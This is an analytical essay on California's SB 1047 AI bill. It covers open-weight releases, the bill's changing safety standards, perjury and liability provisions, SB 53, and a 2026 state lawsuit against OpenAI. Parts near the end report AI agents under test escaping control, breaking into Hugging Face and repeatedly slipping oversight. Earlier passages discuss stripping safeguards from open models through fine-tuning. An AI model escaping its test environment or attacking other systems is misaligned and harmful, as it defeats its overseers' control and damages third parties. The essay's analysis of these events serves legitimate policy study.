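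Both sides accepted that an open model's safety protections could be removed. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, acknowledged in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that anyone could subvert them, and Mowshowitz called precautions on open models "trivial to undo".

A developer that publishes weights therefore cannot rely mainly on refusals. It has to find out what the model can do once someone has removed them. If the modified model gives little help toward a critical harm, the developer has a good case for releasing the weights. If it gives a great deal of help, the developer may have to withhold the weights or train a model on data that excludes the dangerous material.

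The enrolled version encouraged this kind of test by having developers explain how their procedures assessed later modifications. The sponsors' *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said developers could open-source any covered model if they first tested it and reached a reasonable judgment about its safety.

OpenAI later ran such a test without SB 1047 requiring it. Before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It reported that this version still fell short of the "high" level in OpenAI's own safety framework. The test showed that a developer can check for malicious fine-tuning before release, but it gave less evidence of what a company would do with a model that failed.

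### Howard's case for regulating deployment

Jeremy Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, argued that the law should not regulate the release of models. Howard helped devise the method used to train modern language models, in which developers first train a general model and then fine-tune it. He wrote in mid-June, when the June 5 version of the bill was current.

Howard distinguished between releasing a model and deploying it, neither of which the bill defined. Releasing a model means giving other people its weights and code. Deploying it means running a system that uses them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and a company can do this without releasing the model.

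Howard argued that running a model is only arithmetic and can do no harm until someone connects the model to the world. The company running a system can monitor its inputs and outputs and have people check its decisions, but a developer has no equivalent way to build lasting safeguards into weights. If the law required a model to be safe before release, he argued, no open model could comply, while companies that deploy their models without releasing the weights would be unaffected, so the best models would all be closed.

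Howard's main example was Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang followed the Chinese government's line. A modified version called Dolphin gave very different answers on both subjects after fine-tuning that took about 0.03 percent as long as Qwen 2's training. Howard compared this with the 25 percent rule, which allowed more than 800 times as much fine-tuning and would have made Qwen 2's developer responsible for Dolphin's new behavior.

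Howard proposed replacing "covered model" with "covered system" and adding up the compute of every model in the system, including fine-tuned and merged ones. The rules would then apply to deployment, including inside a company. He later added a note that the Assembly's privacy committee had told him the original definition was meant for systems. The enrolled bill still banned the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk.

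Howard was right that a developer cannot lock a safeguard into published weights. His remedy, rules on deployment, suits companies that intend to obey the law but does much less about the people SB 1047 was most concerned with. Someone who downloads a model to help build a biological weapon will ignore those rules. Howard partly conceded this when he wrote that regulation cannot control what people do. If the model helps that person, release is the last point at which the law can deal with the developer.

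So the argument depends on how much a stripped model can help, which the Qwen example does not show. The example shows that a little fine-tuning can change what a model will say, but not that fine-tuning gave the model dangerous knowledge it had lacked.

Howard also overstated how strict the duty was. The June 5 version required reasonable assurance about a short list of catastrophes, not about every harm an open model could cause, and it specified that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

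### Ng and Ball on the duties that remained

Ng, like Howard, thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. He wanted rules for applications of AI, such as a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, rather than for the underlying technology. He also criticized developers' duty, as he quoted it, to guard against "unsafe post-training modifications of, the covered model and all covered model derivatives". He asked how they could comply when leading researchers disagreed about how to protect a model.

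Ng's quotation has an ellipsis after those words. In the enrolled text, the words there are "controlled by the developer", and the committee's staff used the same phrase when they summarized the duty in June. That phrase was the most important part of the sentence for open-weight developers, because it excluded derivatives on other people's computers. Ng had a fair point that the duty was vague, but his quotation made it look much wider than it was.

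Other duties did extend to copies the developer no longer controlled. In AGORA's copy of the enrolled version, the duty to install safeguards and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk both covered derivatives, with no requirement that the developer still control them.

Ball based his case on these duties, and he described them accurately. He feared that the result would be close to strict liability, especially for companies that had published their models' weights. Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm however careful it has been. He wrote that people could trick nearly any model into giving instructions for a cyberattack, and that the courts would have to decide which instructions were "precise". He also worried that protecting a model against harmful fine-tuning might make it worse at ordinary tasks, and that the bill did not say how to weigh that protection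 against performance.

Ball also objected to the annual compliance statement because it had to assess how the protocol might fall short. He argued that an open-weight developer would in effect have to admit every year that its model was less secure than a closed one, and that others could use this admission against it. But the bill required developers of closed models to file the same statement.

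His worry about performance was weaker, because a court judging reasonable care can normally consider how burdensome a precaution would have been. He went too far when he compared SB 1047 to a 1984 law that would have made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with their machines. Under the enrolled version, a developer was not liable just because someone had used its model to cause such harm.

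Ball wrote that if models became dangerous enough, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with them. He did not believe models were that dangerous yet, and he wanted evidence before the state made open release riskier for developers.

### When the first developer would not have been responsible

Supporters replied that ordinary negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz argued that a company that carelessly released a dangerous model could face lawsuits whether or not SB 1047 passed. Ball saw liability waivers as a foundation of open-source software. But a license waiver normally binds only the people who accept the license, so it might not stop a claim by someone else who was injured with the model's help.

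The enrolled version also excluded harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled. As an example, Calvin said the original developer would not be responsible if a bad actor modified a safe model to make it highly dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

The exclusion protected some open models better than others. Suppose someone used the $2,000 copy to attack a power grid. If another open model would have served just as well, the developer could argue that its release had made little difference. That argument would fail if its model was clearly the best available, because few attackers could spend $100 million training a substitute. The most capable open model therefore got the least protection, which fit the bill's purpose but also gave companies a reason not to be the first to publish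 weights at a new level of ability.

Another exclusion covered models combined with other software, including other models. The developer would not have been responsible unless its model had materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm. If a hacking program found and exploited weaknesses by itself and used a covered model only to translate its reports, the model's developer would not have answered for the attack. Critics had pointed out in the spring that, under the bill as it then stood, the developer of a harmless model might share the blame for harm caused by a dangerous one.

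Mowshowitz argued that nobody should release a model if its release would materially enable a catastrophe and no reasonable precaution would be enough. He wrote that the law would restrict open models more than closed ones only to the extent that open models were more dangerous.

The opponents were therefore right that SB 1047 could have deterred open release, and it was meant to do so for these models. It might also have deterred the release of safer models, because a company would have had to guess how a court would treat changes made by strangers. The August amendments reduced that risk by limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Some risk remained because the ban on release applied before any harm occurred, and the Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce it.

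## Did developers have to guarantee safety or risk prison?

Opponents of SB 1047 often claimed that developers would have to prove their models could never help cause a catastrophe, and that they could be jailed for a mistake in the proof. The two claims reinforced each other. Nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous use, so a bill that required developers to swear to such a proof would have turned honest developers into criminals.

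Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made both claims in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview the firm published on June 19, when the June 5 version of the bill was still current. He said developers had to show that their models "can't possibly be used" for any hazardous capability, asked how anyone could "prove a negative", and warned that no rational founder or researcher would risk "jail time". The firm's introduction to the interview more accurately described jail as a possible penalty for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator.

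No version of the bill required developers to guarantee safety, although the spring wording came closest. Until August, the bill would also have required developers to submit some documents under penalty of perjury.

### From excluding a possibility to taking care

Under the bill's first and strictest standard, which lasted until June, a developer claiming the limited duty exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. In the bill's April 8 text, a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

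A developer without the exemption had to name tests in its protocol that could meet the same standard, but it could still release a model that failed them. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a hazardous model or that its safeguards would be "sufficient to prevent critical harms". The April text did not define reasonable assurance, and safeguards sufficient to prevent a harm sound much like a guarantee. By June 5 Wiener had softened this part too, so the safeguards only had to prevent an "unreasonable risk" of critical harms.

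The June 5 version also used "reasonable assurance" for the exemption and the tests, and specified that the term did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". From June 20, the protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In August Wiener replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care." Nathan Calvin explained in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. The change shifted the standard from how confident a developer could be in the result to what the developer did. Brookings thought reasonable assurance had probably demanded more of developers, but that courts had hundreds of years of precedent on reasonable care. It expected the change to make safety less rigorous and increase legal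 certainty.

The California Legislature's enrolled version listed four things for a court to consider:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

The June 20 version had a similar list, but only as guidance for jury instructions. The Frontier Model Division was to draft those instructions, and the state's Judicial Council could decline to adopt them. The August amendments put the list into the law itself.

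### A developer with doubts

Suppose a company has trained a covered model and wants to sell access to it from its own servers. The company tests whether the model could help someone make a dangerous virus. In 37 of 40 trials, the model is no more useful than a textbook. In the other three, it works out why a laboratory procedure failed, which a beginner would struggle to do alone. One outside biologist thinks this would matter little in practice, and another disagrees. The company plans to train the model to refuse such requests and to monitor its customers, but still has doubts.

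Under the April 8 version, the company could not have claimed the exemption, because three good answers and disagreement between the experts leave a real possibility that the model is at least close to a hazardous capability. The company might still have been able to release the model without the exemption.

The June 5 version allowed a developer to claim the exemption without being certain, but the developer needed good grounds for confidence that its model would not even come close to having a hazardous capability. A cautious company would probably not have claimed the exemption under that standard.

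Under the June 20 version, the company would have had to assess the risk that remained after refusals and monitoring. It might have needed better evidence, such as a trial in which beginners attempt a harmless version of the procedure with and without the model. If the model made little difference, the company could have released it without resolving every doubt.

Under the enrolled version, a court would have examined what the company did. The company could have met its duty of care, even if its judgment later proved wrong, by investigating the three answers, recording the experts' disagreement and adding safeguards at least as good as its competitors'. It would probably have broken the law if it had released the model on schedule without acting on the results.

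Careful testing would not always have been enough, because the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk applied even to developers who had taken care. If the trial had shown that beginners gained a great deal, and the safeguards could not prevent it, the company could not have released the model.

The April, June and enrolled versions all barred release if an unreasonable risk remained, which allowed some risk. Wiener (2024) wrote in a letter of May 20 that developers did not have to reduce risk to zero because "that would be impossible". He was right about release, but for the exemption, the version of the bill at that time still had the stricter wording about excluding a possibility.

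### The Caltech letter and "every possible use"

Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) opposed the bill in a letter. Brookings quotes their phrase "virtually impossible" when discussing claims that developers would have to prove, guarantee or certify that no use of a model could cause catastrophic harm. Brookings agreed that nobody could be that confident, because it is hard to find out everything a large model can do. But when the letter came out, the bill required only reasonable assurance, which it explicitly said did not mean full certainty. If the researchers were describing what the bill required, they got the requirement wrong, although they were right about the technology.

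Fei-Fei Li wrote in August, when the July 3 version was current, that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to "predict every possible use of their model". Whether or not the bill covered such people, its duties concerned only critical harms. A developer did not have to predict that students would cheat with its model or that a scammer would use it to write emails. But Li's complaint has some merit, because to judge whether a model could contribute to mass casualties, a developer has to consider a wide range of uses, including uses by people who have altered the model.

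The June 5 version limited how much foresight the exemption required. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) reproduces the passage, which the committee deleted along with the exemption. Under that passage, an exemption was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk counted as foreseeable if it had already been identified by the developer of a comparable model, a government standards body or a testing organization that such a body cited. A developer would therefore probably not have been at fault for missing a danger that nobody had noticed. This version was in print when Midha said that developers had to prove a negative.

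The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) made a similar mistake in June. It said that the exemption "would require developers to guarantee", even before training their models, that nobody could misuse them. The letter was right about the timing, but the exemption had been optional since April and had never required a guarantee.

The committee's staff, like some of the bill's opponents, used loose language. They called the bill's requirements "not onerous", but also wrote that the original developer was responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of a model that others had fine-tuned below the limit. A reader who relied on the official analysis could have reached the same conclusion as the coalition.

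Critics had a stronger case when they complained that the standard was vague. Before June 5 the bill did not define reasonable assurance, and afterwards it specified only what the term did not mean. A developer could not have told from the text where it needed to be between "probably safe" and "practically certain". The size of the possible harm made this harder to judge, because a one-in-a-hundred chance that a product breaks may be acceptable, but the same chance of mass casualties is probably not. Reasonable care was easier to interpret because courts had long applied it, though mostly to more familiar products.

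Some opponents applied the old argument to the new standard. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), written after the August amendments, described a duty to "provide 'reasonable care'" that models would not create harm. NetChoice and its co-signers kept the old phrasing, which suits an assurance about a result, and so made the duty to take care sound like a promise that nothing would go wrong.

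Eight members of Congress wrote that it was difficult or impossible to "certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including privacy. The enrolled version of the bill did not require anyone to certify an outcome. Their point about privacy was stronger, since a company that has to guard against misuse has a reason to watch what its customers do.

### What officers would have sworn to

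In the June 20 version, a developer had to certify under penalty of perjury that it was complying with the bill, first within 30 days of releasing a model and then every year. A senior officer had to sign the yearly certificate, which covered the same points as the enrolled version's statement of compliance. One of those points was how the protocol might fail, so the officer was not swearing that it could not fail.

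Y Combinator objected in its June letter that, because the bill included a perjury penalty, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener quoted this in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* and called it "categorically false". He wrote that perjury requires knowingly lying under oath, for example on a tax return or a driver's license application. He said a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model's performance would not qualify.

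The California perjury test that Brookings quotes supports him. The accused must have willfully stated that something was true while knowing it was false. Someone who fails to anticipate a misuse does not know about it, so the developer in Y Combinator's example would lack the knowledge that perjury requires.

Suppose an officer of the company in the example had sworn that the company considered the risk low, and the model later helped someone make a virus. She would have been wrong about the risk, but she would not have committed perjury. She would have been lying if she had already concluded privately that the risk was high.

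Wiener was less fair to Andreessen Horowitz. In the June interview, the firm had described the bill as imposing "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". Wiener called this misleading, partly because he thought it implied that the bill covered start-ups. But he also acknowledged that people who intentionally lied to the government would face criminal liability, which could be what "in some cases" meant. The Legislature's official digest of the June 5 version described the bill as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury".

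Midha next spoke in the interview of criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad", but no version of the bill provided for that.

### Swearing to an estimate

Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully in its letter of August 2, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), conceding that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. The firm added that California's precise standard is willfulness, which means being willing to do the act and knowing the relevant facts. An officer could therefore commit perjury without intending to break the law, but would have to know that the statement was false.

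The firm was also concerned about what officers would have to swear to. Nobody can measure exactly how much harm a model might do or how likely a protocol is to fail, so officers would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them. The firm feared they could face prosecution for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood".

The standard the firm described does not support that fear. The certificate covered harms that the model might "reasonably" cause, so an officer could leave out a remote one in good faith. An officer could also swear truthfully to an uncertain estimate by explaining the uncertainty. If the officer in the example had written that the company considered the risk low and that one of its two experts disagreed, her statement would have remained true whatever the model later did. Swearing flatly that the model was safe would have been much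 riskier for her.

Even so, officers had some reason to worry. Prosecutors have to infer what a person knew from evidence, and after a catastrophe they would read the company's internal messages. They could present the second biologist's warning as proof that the officer knew the risk was high. Brookings reported that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause this way. A jury might acquit the officer, but only after a long and expensive case. To avoid that, a company might discourage employees from recording doubts or running tests that could raise new ones, which would make its models less safe.

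Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited Joost Impink and colleagues (2021), who found that beyond a certain level, more financial disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The prediction is plausible because listing an extra risk takes a company little effort, while omitting one might have serious consequences for it.

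The firm had a weaker case when it complained that developers would have to certify risks before their products were commercially available. That was true of the exemption certificates in the spring, but both the June 20 and the enrolled versions set the first deadline at 30 days after release.

### Claims about police and arrests

The bill gave the Frontier Model Division no power to arrest or prosecute anyone. The Division would review certificates, write guidance, accredit auditors and advise the Attorney General. Brookings quotes one of the more extreme criticisms, which claimed that the Division would have "police powers" to "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

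The bill did not make it a crime to train, study or publish a model, although the claim, taken literally, implied that police could arrest researchers for publishing one. A company that released a model with an unreasonable risk faced a civil lawsuit. The criminal risk came from the sworn certificates, and most researchers would never have signed the yearly one because that was senior executives' job.

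### What replaced the perjury clause

The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury, so developers would submit "statements of compliance" to the Attorney General instead of sworn certificates. Calvin's overview described the bill as imposing "no new criminal liability" and the statements as subject to existing law on giving false documents to a public agency. Earlier versions of the official digest were labeled "Local Program: YES" because expanding a crime creates work for local authorities. With the perjury penalty gone, the enrolled version was labeled "NO".

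Tech Policy Press reported that civil penalties had replaced the criminal ones, and Brookings described the new liability as civil. Calvin did not say whether the existing law he referred to was only civil. The enrolled version banned false or materially misleading statements about a safety protocol, but only if they violated another state law. It separately banned auditors from knowingly misrepresenting anything important in their reports.

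Senior officers still had to sign a statement covering the same points, but no longer under oath. They therefore still faced the difficulty of putting their names to an uncertain estimate.

Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference. Prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove, so a perjury clause mostly emphasizes that people should tell the truth. Brookings added that a deliberate lie about a safety protocol might deserve criminal punishment, given how much harm could follow.

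The rarity of convictions is better evidence of how the law is enforced than of how much executives fear it. An executive who has never heard of anyone going to prison for such a certificate may still hesitate to sign one, and cautious people are likely to hesitate more than liars. The amendment may therefore have reassured honest officers more than it protected dishonest ones.

Wiener could have reassured developers without removing the oath, by protecting good-faith errors. The bill had such a protection in the spring, but the committee deleted it along with the exemption, and the rewritten section on developers' duties had no similar rule for the certificates. SB 53 gained one in 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its amendments exempted statements from the ban on false or misleading statements if the developer made them in good faith and they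 were reasonable in the circumstances.

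## Did the bill create new liability or restate existing law?

With the perjury clause gone, a developer's legal exposure under SB 1047 was almost entirely to civil lawsuits. Wiener wrote on July 1 that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm. He called the liability in his bill "profoundly smaller and more narrow". Andreessen Horowitz replied on August 2 that the bill "does expand developer liability", with remedies "well beyond existing tort law".

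Wiener's premise was right, but his comparison was misleading because a developer would have faced liability under both the bill and existing law. The enrolled bill, as reproduced in AGORA, describes its duties as "cumulative" with those under other laws and leaves every existing remedy in place, so even a small new liability would have increased the total. Wiener was writing under a heading about start-ups, though, and a company outside the bill's thresholds would have had no new liability.

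### What an injured person could already do

The usual tort claim for carelessness is negligence. The injured person has to prove four things:

- Duty: the developer owed them reasonable care. California law generally assumes that people owe this to anyone they might foreseeably hurt, but courts can make exceptions.
- Breach: the developer was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been.
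- Causation: the carelessness led to the injury, and the connection is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible.
- Damage: the person suffered a loss that the law compensates.

A patient injured when criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers can easily prove damage. To prove breach, she has to show what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult in an industry with few settled practices. Causation may be harder still, because the criminals chose to attack and might have succeeded with another tool. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible for making a foreseeable crime possible, but in 2024 they had almost no experience applying that rule to AI models.

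SB 1047 would have made an injured person's negligence case easier to prove, although only the Attorney General could have sued for a breach of the bill's safety duties. The plaintiff could have used the developer's published protocol and audit report as evidence. California courts also presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. Wiener's letter did not mention this indirect effect on private lawsuits.

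Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing liability was limited because contracts between developers and users govern most software. It cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank*, a 2022 case in which the California Supreme Court rejected a homeowner's negligence claim over how a bank handled his requests to change his mortgage. The case concerned purely economic loss, meaning lost money without physical injury or property damage. A business that loses sales because its AI supplier's service fails must usually rely on its contract, which may limit the supplier's liability to a small sum.

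That limit would protect a developer much less in the disasters SB 1047 addressed. People injured by a biological weapon, for example, would have suffered physical harm, and most would never have signed a contract with the developer.

The firm's argument was stronger for some cyberattacks. If an attack cut off a city's power, a shop that lost only a week's sales would probably have no negligence claim, even without a contract. In 2019, the California Supreme Court rejected similar claims from businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak. The enrolled version of the bill allowed the Attorney General to seek "monetary damages" without limiting them to physical harm, so it might have covered losses that negligence law excludes. It did not specify how a court should calculate those damages or who should receive them.

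The firm also called the bill unnecessary because federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws mainly punish the attacker and do little about a developer that carelessly made the attack possible.

### What the bill would have added

SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety protocol, build a shutdown capability and hire an auditor every year. Negligence law does not require these steps, and a developer could have violated the bill's requirements without hurting anyone, so Andreessen Horowitz was right to count them as new obligations. The firm also warned that competitors could use public records requests to obtain confidential reports, but the enrolled version exempted the protocols and audit reports sent to the Attorney General from such requests.

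The civil penalties, tied to the cost of a model's training compute, were new too. For violations from January 1, 2026, they would have been up to 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for each later one. Three violations involving a model whose training compute cost $100 million could have cost its developer up to $70 million. The bill used average cloud prices at the time of training, so a company could not have reduced its penalty by training on its own cheaper machines. Salaries and the cost of data did not count.

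The calculation was less clear for someone who became a developer by fine-tuning another company's covered model, because the text supports counting either the fine-tuning cost alone or the original training cost as well. If the fine-tuning cost $10 million and the original training cost $100 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $1 million counting only the fine-tuning, or $11 million counting both.

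Damages would have come on top of the penalty and could easily have been much larger. If a model that cost $100 million to train had enabled a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage, a first penalty of $10 million would have equaled only 2 percent of that damage. The penalty would have mattered more when a violation did little damage or only created an imminent threat. Andreessen Horowitz called the penalties "massive", which is fair for a small company but less so for one that can spend $100 million on a single training run.

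Injured people could already seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, under an existing section of California's Civil Code. That section requires a plaintiff to prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek punitive damages under the same section.

The bill would also have voided contract terms that waived liability for violating it or shifted that liability to customers in exchange for access. For example, a developer could not have required its customers to pay its penalties. The clause covered only liability under SB 1047, so it did not affect the ordinary contract limits that Andreessen Horowitz had described.

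Under a related clause, if a developer had purposely and unreasonably put a model in a subsidiary with few assets to avoid liability, a court could have made the rest of the group pay. Courts can already do this in some cases, but the bill would have required them to do it as far as the law allowed.

### Could the state have sued before a catastrophe?

Wiener wrote on July 1 that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". The June 20 version of the bill, which was current that day, did not limit enforcement to such cases.

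The Assembly committee's staff had noted that a court could order a shutdown over an imminent threat to public safety, which can exist before any catastrophe happens. Brookings went further and wrote that, before the August amendments, the Attorney General could sue over negligent safety practices that had not yet harmed anyone. If Wiener's description had been accurate, he would not have needed to amend the bill in August to limit the penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat.

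His description did not fit the enrolled version either. Its penalties could follow even minor injury, property damage or theft, not only a catastrophe. If a developer had neglected a required safeguard and its model then damaged $50,000 worth of equipment, the state could have sought a penalty of millions of dollars. Theft of the model's own weights might also have been enough, since weights are arguably property.

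Brookings overstated the August change. It wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. In AGORA's copy of the enrolled text, the condition about harm or threat applies only to the civil penalty. Injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, are listed separately, without that condition. The Attorney General could therefore have asked a court to make a developer write a missing protocol or delay a dangerous release before anyone was hurt, though a judge might have refused if the danger seemed remote.

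### What Anthropic asked for

The limit on penalties came from Anthropic. In a letter to Wiener on July 23, 2024, the company declined to support the bill unless he amended it. One of its main objections was that the bill allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions would work against catastrophic risks, so officials might enforce the wrong ones and burden developers needlessly. It wanted companies to design their own protocols and be liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

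Wiener accepted much of this. He limited the penalties, dropped the Frontier Model Division, and made the quality of a developer's protocol part of the test for reasonable care. He kept the audits and the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions. On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

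Brookings thought the limit on enforcement had significantly weakened the bill's protection. Whether it did depends on how well the threat of a lawsuit after a disaster makes a company careful beforehand, which legal scholars had debated long before SB 1047.

### Is tort law enough for a catastrophe?

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, because it lets them choose their own precautions. It works badly when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or might escape a lawsuit.

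Both considerations apply to AI. Anthropic's objection was essentially about knowledge, since developers knew more than the state about their models. The case for SB 1047 rested more on the size of the possible harm. A company worth $20 billion that causes $200 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the other nine tenths give its owners no extra financial reason to be careful.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) argues that courts could deal with this problem, but not with ordinary negligence alone. It proposes strict liability for some AI harms, and punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. A developer would then pay for the risk it took even if the catastrophe didn't happen.

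In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, published by the research organization RAND, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey (2024) concluded that developers who neglected precautions already faced substantial liability. They were less sure how courts would treat harm caused by someone who misused a model, and expected states to differ. Their work supports Wiener's claim that developers were already exposed to liability, but also suggests that few could have predicted how much.

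Uncertainty about existing law was one argument for a statute. Brookings wrote that SB 1047 "largely clarifies" the care that existing law already required. That is a fair description of the duty of reasonable care, but the bill's audits and penalties had no equivalent in negligence law.

### What SB 53 left out

Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, dropped the general duty of reasonable care and the penalties tied to compute cost. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier draft as narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency, with no particular standards for developers' safety plans. Fortune (2026) reported that the enacted law requires major AI companies to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. Companies therefore choose most of the commitments that the state can punish them for breaking.

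The maximum penalty is also lower. The law firm O'Melveny puts it at $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving the cheapest covered model.

SB 53 soon turned out not to cover a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state official told lawmakers in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that the incident also fell outside the law's enforcement rules. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, therefore had to look for older laws.

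### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued on November 16, 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A section of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as safety.

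Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Much of this resembles a negligence case, alleging that OpenAI could foresee the danger and did too little about it. But the state does not have to show that it was injured, and it mainly wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests models. At his press conference, Bonta described the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Wiener had made much the same argument about existing law two years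 earlier.

The nuisance claim may be difficult to prove. OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company did not interfere with the rights of the public. Bonta answers that any service relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time. He has some precedent for using nuisance law against a manufacturer, since a California appeals court in 2017 upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint while knowing it was dangerous. But lead paint was in many people's homes, whereas OpenAI's agents were running experimental models that the public could not yet use.

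The claim about misleading statements is more conventional. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted only 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, far below SB 1047's $10 million. But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. Counting this way produced a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in a case over pelvic mesh implants. Penalties under existing law can therefore be much lower or much higher than under SB 1047, depending on how a judge counts violations.

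OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. This argument may help its defense because common practice is relevant to what counts as reasonable, but a court could still find the whole industry careless.

Other plaintiffs are testing tort law more directly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, includes claims of negligence and strict product liability. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). These cases support Wiener's narrower point that people can sue AI developers under existing law, but they do not yet show that the plaintiffs can win.

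### Would SB 1047 have made the case easier?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right about reporting, assuming the models met the bill's size and cost thresholds. The bill would have required incident reports within 72 hours, and hundreds of agents escaping a test and attacking another company would likely have qualified if the episode demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

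A penalty is less certain. The bill's ban on using or releasing a dangerous model did not apply to "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was testing these models. Bonta would have had to argue that the tests were unreasonable, or rely on the duties that applied before training, such as maintaining cybersecurity and having a safety protocol and following it. OpenAI could have replied that the duty of care concerned only critical harms, and that this break-in caused far less than $500 million in damage.

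The larger advantage might have been access to evidence. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Under SB 1047 he could have requested OpenAI's unredacted safety protocol and an independent auditor's report on whether the company had followed it.

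## Would start-ups and academics have been covered?

SB 1047's duties to test models, hire auditors and report safety incidents applied only to developers of covered models. Wiener wrote on July 1 that this meant "only large labs, not startups". Andreessen Horowitz answered on August 2 that the bill had "no carve out for startups". Both were partly right. None of the main versions exempted companies for being young or small, or exempted universities as such. The spring texts excluded "an application developer using sourced models" from the definition of a developer, which would have protected most start-ups that build products on another company's model. The Assembly committee's staff deleted that list of exclusions in June because it created loopholes, and defined a developer as whoever trained the model. After that, a start-up that trained models was outside the bill only if its models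 were too small or too cheap to be covered.

### The performance clause

The spring versions could also cover a model because of its expected performance on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The California Legislature's February text also included models that fell short on one benchmark but had "similar general capability", and gave no way to measure that capability. The April 16 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dropped the clause on general capability and set the threshold at the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

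The standard was fixed at the 2024 level, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds every year, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^23 operations in 2029. That would cost less than $600,000 even at 2024 prices, which a small start-up or a well-funded university lab could afford. The bill would have covered their models even if those were far behind the best models of 2029.

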